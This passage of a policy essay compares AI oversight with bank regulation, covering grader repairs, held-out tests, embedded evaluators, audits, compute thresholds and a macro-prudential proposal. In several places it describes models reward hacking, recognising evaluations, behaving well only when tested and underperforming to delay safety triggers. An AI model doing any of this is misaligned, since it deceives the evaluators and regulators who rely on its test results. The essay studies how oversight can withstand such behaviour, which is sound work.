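A developer can also examine a model far more closely than a supervisor can examine a bank. It can copy the model, give the copies different conditions and compare the results, which a supervisor cannot do with a bank. In one version of an experiment, OpenAI told a model that scoring above a certain level would prevent its release. In the other version, it told the model that scoring below that level would prevent release. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version. Outside evaluators can also get close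 access to a model. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's full chain of thought and a version of the model without its guardrails.

Retraining is also more powerful than a fine, because it can change the model's behaviour directly. Just as Kane's parents hoped for a child who went to bed because sleep mattered, a developer can try to train a model to behave well for the right reasons. But the developer can't confirm from these tests alone that the training succeeded, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them too.

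Speed is harder to compare. Banks took years to find some loopholes, whereas a model may adapt within a single training run. In the earlier example, if the program completes ten rounds a day, the shortcut takes over on the first day, and a developer that reviews the run once a week would find it six days later. But the developer can correct its grader the same day, without consulting an industry or waiting for Congress. Most of its delay comes from noticing and diagnosing the problem. The developer can also stop this kind of adaptation by pausing the run, whereas a bank regulator cannot pause banks' search for loopholes.

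### Engineering faults or strategic behaviour

On one view, these behaviours are engineering faults, so a model that cheats has learned from a bad grader and the remedy is a better grader. OpenAI's guidelines largely take this approach, recommending that developers clean the training data, correct graders so that they penalise cheating, and track how often models recognise tests. *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, November 2026) reports on a promising way to discourage cheating by changing how developers train models. The o3 research also offers some support for this view. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the part of training that OpenAI examined, and the researchers found no sign that the model had taken on a malicious character.

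Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, describes "an escalating conflict with the AI systems we build" and calls the available fixes promising but partial (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to be looking for.

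Both views are compatible with the selection process described above, and a fault in a grader can produce behaviour that looks strategic. They differ over whether repairs will keep working as models become more capable. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that established safety engineering is enough, because applying it to advanced AI raises unanswered scientific questions. Engineers usually show that a system is safe under stated conditions. This evidence is weaker if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

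Developers could check whether a repair has fixed the underlying fault by keeping some tests out of all training and correction. Suppose a repair reduces cheating from 20 percent to 2 percent on the tests that prompted it. If cheating also falls to about 2 percent on the reserved tests, the repair has probably fixed the fault. If it stays near 20 percent on those tests, the model has adapted to particular tests. A fall on the reserved tests would be weaker evidence if the model could recognise them as tests.

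In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. They will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

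## Rules designed to withstand avoidance

A rule lasts longer if avoiding it costs more, if firms take longer to find a way round it, if the regulator responds sooner, or if officials have better reasons to respond. Measures of all four kinds have been tried or debated in finance, and most have a counterpart in AI.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | In finance | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad standards | Avoidance cost | Economic-substance rule in tax law | EU duty to manage systemic risk |
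| A simple second measure | Avoidance cost | Leverage ratio | Triggers that combine several measures |
| Automatic triggers | Regulatory lag, officials' incentives | Prompt corrective action | Capability thresholds that require action |
| Adjustable rules, supervised trials | Regulatory lag | Floating rate ceilings, sandboxes | Power to amend the compute threshold, AI Act sandboxes |
| Outside checkers | Regulatory lag | Credit-rating agencies | Auditors, embedded evaluators |
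| Duties to measure the public's stake | Officials' incentives | Kane's own proposals | Nothing close so far |

No remedy in the table acts only on the avoidance lag, but raising the cost of avoidance tends to lengthen that lag because firms wait for a cheaper method.

### Broad standards

A firm can tell from a detailed rule exactly what is allowed. A broad standard forbids arrangements because of their purpose or effect, so a firm that finds a gap in the wording cannot be sure of escaping the standard. One example in American tax law is the economic-substance doctrine, which the courts developed and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. A transaction qualifies for a tax benefit only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving federal tax. If the transaction fails this test, the penalty is 20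 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction.

In Kane's terms, the doctrine raises the cost of avoidance by adding the risk of losing in court. Suppose an undisclosed scheme saves a company $10 million in tax and costs $1 million in legal fees. If the tax authority finds the scheme and wins in court, the company owes the $10 million plus a $4 million penalty. The scheme is profitable on average unless the authority has at least about a 64 percent chance of finding it and winning. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 90 percent. So even a severe standard deters little if the authority rarely finds such schemes or often loses in court. Regulators also need clear legal backing, which the Federal Reserve lacked when the Supreme Court struck down its definition of a bank in 1986.

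Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised whole firms using broad standards. It set goals, let firms decide how to meet them, and focused on whether their internal controls were sound. Ford (2014), in *Financial Innovation and Flexible Regulation*, reports that the FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, claimed in May 2006 that this approach could achieve the law's aims more reliably, cost less and encourage innovation. Sixteen months later, depositors ran on Northern Rock, a £114 billion lender under the FSA's supervision. By the end of 2007 the Bank of England had lent it about £25 billion, according to Kane, and the government nationalised it in February 2008.

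One failure is not enough to blame principles-based regulation, since hundreds of American thrifts failed under detailed rules. Ford's more specific criticism is that regulators who assumed financial innovation was beneficial and too fast for them to follow had no basis for objecting to a new product. They relied on the firm's own controls, which the firm was struggling to keep up to date with its new products.

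The EU's duty to manage systemic risk resembles the FSA's approach more than the tax doctrine, because the AI Office mostly reviews how developers manage their own risks. The penalties are large. If a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a month of safety tests and its maximum fine is $600 million, a one-in-three chance of that fine would cancel the gain. Restrictions on sales might cost the developer more. But few people supervise the most capable models and no court has ruled on what the duty requires, so the chance of detecting and proving a breach is hard to estimate and may be low.

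Rules this broad leave firms uncertain about what they require. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, cite surveys in which unclear AI rules led companies to hesitate over investment and prepare unevenly for compliance. The EU AI Act leaves technical detail to European standards bodies, and the necessary standards were still missing when they wrote. They argue that some uncertainty is useful, because officials and engineers have to work out together what a phrase such as "risk management" means in software, and fixing the answer too early would stop them learning. That argument is reasonable for regulation as a whole, but the uncertainty is harder on start-ups, which have to pay lawyers in the meantime, than on large developers, which can afford the lawyers and may even help to settle what the rules mean.

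### A simple rule behind a complicated one

A regulator can also keep its detailed rule and add a cruder one as a backstop. The leverage ratio, for example, ignores banks' estimates of risk, so banks cannot meet it by making their risk models more optimistic. American regulators wrote a new version for the largest banks after the financial crisis for this reason, as Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018) explain in *Leverage Rule Arbitrage*. But because the ratio treats all assets alike, it gives banks a reason to replace safe assets with riskier ones that earn more.

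Regulators adopted a uniform leverage rule in 1981, but by 1987 Volcker was complaining that it encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe assets. Regulators responded by introducing risk weights. After banks learned to understate their risks, regulators brought the leverage ratio back.

The new rule allowed a better test than the old one because it covered only some banks. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2018), by the same three researchers, compared the 15 banks under the rule with the 18 next largest, using confidential records of more than 75,000 securities. After regulators settled the details in September 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. For a bank with $100 billion of securities, that is $400 million more income a year. The records also suggest that the covered banks bought riskier securities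 rather than only selling safe ones.

There was no similar shift in their loans. *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, suggests that buying different securities was cheaper and more predictable than finding new borrowers. A supervisor who looked only at lending would have missed the change. The shift began more than three years before the rule took effect in January 2018, so the avoidance lag was negative.

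Choi and colleagues did not find that the banks became more likely to fail. The banks that the rule constrained most had also raised more capital, which may have offset their riskier securities. Choi and colleagues concluded that the rule limited borrowing but did not seem to make banks safer overall.

Using both rules together limits what a bank can gain by avoiding either one. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital, $100 billion of assets and $40 billion of risk-weighted assets. Under a 5 percent leverage ratio, it cannot add any assets. An 8 percent risk-based rule allows it $62.5 billion of risk-weighted assets, so it can still replace up to $22.5 billion of government bonds, which have a weight of zero, with company bonds at full weight. Large banks had this kind of room at the end of 2013, when all those under the new rule exceeded the risk-based requirement by at least two percentage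 points and six fell short of the leverage requirement.

AI laws also combine measures, and how they do so affects how easily developers can avoid them. California's heaviest duties apply only to a developer that exceeds both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue. This spares small companies, but it also lets a developer avoid the duties by staying below either threshold. The EU presumes systemic risk above its compute threshold and can also designate a model below it. Its rules are harder to avoid because a developer has to escape both the presumption and designation.

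Reuel and Undheim's *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) predicted that developers would respond to a single compute threshold by splitting a model into several products, each trained with slightly less compute than the threshold. Officials could respond by designating the smaller models for regulation, provided they have evidence about what those models can do. But designation also gives officials discretion, so a developer just below the threshold cannot know in advance whether it will have to comply.

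### Triggers that require action

The escalating penalties introduced in 1991 are officially called prompt corrective action. Regulators must impose them as a bank's capital falls, so they have less room to delay in the hope that the bank recovers, which should shorten the regulatory lag.

The financial crisis severely tested prompt corrective action. More than 300 insured institutions failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* reports that every failed bank that had gone through the process cost the fund money, and that the losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not. Bad loans and poor management had been visible well before capital fell to the level that triggered action, and the agencies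 had sometimes been slow to press the banks about these problems.

The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any bank that survived because it feared the restrictions and raised new capital. But the triggers clearly came too late for many banks, because reported capital falls only after a bank admits its losses. Suppose a bank's true capital ratio drops by one percentage point each quarter, and its accounts show each loss a year late. When the accounts show 2 percent, the point at which regulators prepare to close the bank, its true ratio is minus 2 percent, so the insurance fund loses money even if regulators follow the law exactly.

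According to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, GAO described three ways to improve prompt corrective action: raise the capital levels, take account of a bank's risk profile, or add another trigger. In the example, if regulators raised the closing level from 2 to 6 percent, they would act while the true ratio was still 2 percent. They would also close some healthy banks that were briefly short of capital. The other two options require a measure that warns of trouble earlier than capital does, and banks would then have a reason to manage that measure instead.

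The AI equivalent is a rule that requires a developer to add safeguards or stop when tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Two conditions for success are weak in AI, the first of which is permanence. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, whereas a bank has no power to repeal prompt corrective action.

The second is a measure that everybody can agree on. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. If a law required extra safeguards above 24 hours, the model would need them under two of METR's three methods, but not under its usual one. A model that performs worse when it recognises a test could also delay the trigger, as late accounts do for a bank.

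### Rules that adjust and supervised trials

An adjustable rule shortens the regulatory lag because officials can change a number in it without a new law, or because the number is tied to something that changes on its own. For example, the interest-rate ceiling on the savings certificate of 1978 moved with the Treasury bill rate, though this did not stop money-market funds from growing.

The EU AI Act uses the first method. It empowers the Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold as technology changes, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, although Reuel and Undheim wrote that the Act had no provision for updating it. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a model with an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would need an eighth as many, and the Commission would have to lower the threshold just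 as far to keep covering such models. The lower threshold would also cover many smaller developers, whose models may by then be ordinary.

The Act leaves the timing to the Commission, so Reuel and Undheim's suggestion that a law should specify when officials must review a definition is still useful. Without such a duty, officials may never use their power to adjust a rule. They can also use that power to loosen the rule, and a developer that expects changes has a reason to keep lobbying for them. Reuel and Undheim list regulatory uncertainty and capture among the risks of the flexible approach they recommend.

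Supervised trials are meant to shorten an earlier part of the lag, the period before officials notice and understand a new product. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests its product for a limited time under the regulator's supervision, often with some relief from the usual rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one in 2016. The AI Act requires every member state to provide one. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act during the trial, though it remains liable for any harm it causes.

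Sandboxes are better at showing officials how honest firms struggle with a rule than how determined firms avoid it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies plan to exploit a gap in the law, and 100 of the others volunteer for a sandbox. Officials would see no avoidance among the 100 volunteers, while 50 of the remaining 900 companies exploit the gap.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe how evidence must pass from companies through national authorities and advisory bodies to the Commission before it can lead to a rule change. In finance, by contrast, a single agency could run a sandbox and then rewrite its own rules. With a sandbox in each country, companies may also favour the most lenient one, as banks did when choosing charters.

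### Who pays the checker

A regulator that lacks the staff to examine everything can rely on someone else's examination. Before 2007, financial regulators relied heavily on credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower or a security is to default. In Canada, for instance, a company could sell short-term commercial paper without the usual disclosures if an approved agency had given the paper an approved rating. According to Ford, the reasoning was that such paper was extremely safe. The Canadian market for asset-backed commercial paper broke down in the summer of 2007.

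The seller of a security usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. Suppose an agency charges $300,000 a rating and a bank brings it 40 securities a year. If one strict rating drove the bank away, the agency would lose $12 million a year, whereas a lenient rating might do no visible damage for years. Kane noted that the agencies collected their fees as soon as a security was sold, and that their staff stood to lose little if a rating was later found to be badly wrong. He accused supervisors of handing over their "duty of vision" without making the agencies answerable for how they performed it, even though the agencies had been very late to downgrade failing securities in earlier downturns.

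AI auditors could face the same pressure. Illinois law requires developers of the most capable models to undergo independent audits. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies generally do for financial audits, an auditor that reports a serious fault risks losing the next contract. A regulator could remove much of that risk by assigning the auditor and paying the fee from a levy on developers. But few qualified auditors may be available, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to.

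Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, see far more than a rating agency did. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. No law requires either company to keep them. Apollo Research's four-month placement at OpenAI will end unless the company renews it. Apollo's terms protect unfavourable findings better than METR's did, since OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post. Even without a fee, an evaluator who depends on the company for access may still soften a conclusion, so it matters who can dismiss evaluators as well as who pays them.

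*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes another proposal, which would make outside oversight compulsory. The government would license private regulators that compete to supervise developers. It would also audit these regulators and set the results they must achieve. The proposal has the attraction that Kane saw in competing bank regulators, but it also has the same weakness. Developers would prefer a lenient regulator unless the government could tell, before a disaster, which regulators were lenient.

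### Kane's own remedy

Kane came to think that better rules would not last unless bankers and officials had different incentives. In *Ethics vs. Ethos in US and UK Megabanking* (2016), he argued that taxpayers who can expect to rescue a large bank are in effect part-owners. They bear its worst losses but receive no dividends. He wanted the law to make managers and regulators measure this stake, pay a fair return on it and protect it from abuse.

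Economists can estimate the return taxpayers are owed for guaranteeing a bank's debts. They treat the guarantee as an option, a contract that pays out if the bank's assets fall below its debts, and estimate its value from the bank's share price and how much that price fluctuates. If the fair charge is 0.3 percent a year on $1 trillion of debt, taxpayers are owed $3 billion a year. Kane and two colleagues made such estimates for American banks from 1974 to 2010. Publishing these figures would make inaction more visible, since an official could no longer say that a failing bank had cost nothing so far.

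Kane had also proposed in 2008 that officials should receive part of their pay years later, depending on how their decisions turned out. An official near the end of a term would then have less reason to leave a hidden shortfall for a successor. But officials would also lose pay because of their successors' mistakes.

Kane's proposal for bankers was harsher. Ten large banks paid $150 billion in fines between 2009 and 2015, but fines on a company fall mostly on its shareholders. Kane wanted penalties for individuals that rose from fines to prosecution, as traffic penalties do, and wrote that "someone warrants jail." Britain had already gone partway. A 2013 law made it a crime to cause a bank to fail through reckless misconduct, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison. A related plan would have made senior bankers prove that they had taken every reasonable step to prevent breaches, but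 Britain dropped it before it took effect.

Kane proposed linking penalties partly to increases in the estimated risk to taxpayers around the time of a rescue. But his estimates rise in recessions and fall in booms, so they would be low while managers were taking the risks and high after a crash, when even a careful bank's shares had dropped. A prosecutor would need other evidence to show that a manager had been reckless rather than unlucky.

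AI has no comparable stake that can be measured well. The nearest equivalent is the expected harm that a developer could not pay for. For the $100 billion developer described earlier, with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, this is $9 billion. But if the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent, the figure ranges from $0.9 billion to $45 billion. The share price does little to narrow this range, because shareholders lose the same $100 billion whether the damage is $200 billion or $1 trillion.

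Officials could still copy the part of Kane's plan that does not depend on a precise price. They could publish their estimates of the risk the public bears, with the assumptions behind them, and later explain why the estimates were wrong. Developers would have to supply much of the evidence, knowing it might be used to argue for tighter rules.

### Macro-prudential rules for AI

Macro-prudential regulation deals with risks that build up across an entire industry, as they did when banks around the world held similar mortgage securities. Mehta's July 2026 proposal applies this idea to the AI systems that developers use internally, before or instead of releasing them. It combines several of the remedies above. The AI Act largely exempts models before release, a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed and that the proposal addresses.

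The first part is a system for reporting dangerous abilities and security failures to a government coordinator, which would pass each report to a group of experts with a plan ready. The coordinator would also look for patterns across reports that no developer could see alone. For example, if the same trick defeated the safeguards at two companies, the coordinator could warn the others. This reporting system is the most useful part of the proposal, and it does not need an exact measure of risk.

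The second part imitates bank capital. A developer whose model scored as more dangerous would have to provide larger "buffers", such as more testing, stricter isolation and slower deployment. Three measures would set their size:

- Effective compute-at-risk is the model's training compute, multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for how much it can do on its own and another for how many systems and users it can affect.
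- Cumulative red-team hours count the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent experts and for those with fuller access.
- An alignment robustness score records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach. Its compute-at-risk is the product of these numbers, 2 × 10²⁶. If the developer can persuade officials to lower the reach score to 0.25, compute-at-risk halves even though the model is the same. The German banks did much the same with their estimates of default. Mehta expects such gaming and proposes using standard tables for the scores, publishing both the developer's figure and the standard one, and requiring outside audits. These sensible precautions are modelled on the limits that Basel III put on banks' models.

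The scores are also relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used models, which is a weakness in a measure of industry-wide risk. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy, the autonomy scores would stay the same and compute-at-risk would not rise. The proposal would partly compensate by also using test results and the crossing of danger thresholds to determine whether progress has sped up enough to justify larger buffers for everyone.

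Weighting hours of testing by the testers' level of access gives developers a reason to open their models to outsiders. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by independent experts with full access to the model's internals count as 1,000, while 1,000 hours spent only sending it questions count as 200. A developer that gave independent experts full access could therefore earn the same credit with a fifth of the hours. But hours measure effort, and a developer could fill them with tests that it expects the model to pass. The proposal would discount repeated tests, although officials would have to be able to recognise them.

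Bank supervisors start from audited accounts and market prices, and a central bank can lend if a bank's capital proves too low. Mehta acknowledges that AI regulators have none of these, and he raises the objection that his ratios might give false assurance. He would treat the ratios as measurements to be tested in exercises, for example by simulating the theft of a model and timing the response. Nobody has run such an exercise yet. Neither of the American agencies he suggests, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the power to demand the reports, so reporting would be voluntary at first.

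A coordinator that received all this information would also be powerful. Mehta warns that a government could use it to watch developers, demand secret access to their models or punish companies out of favour. He proposes limits on what officials may collect and how they may use it, court review, and an expiry date for the scheme unless legislators renew it. The expiry date would force the regular review that Kane wanted for temporary controls, but it would also give the industry a fixed date by which to organise against renewal.
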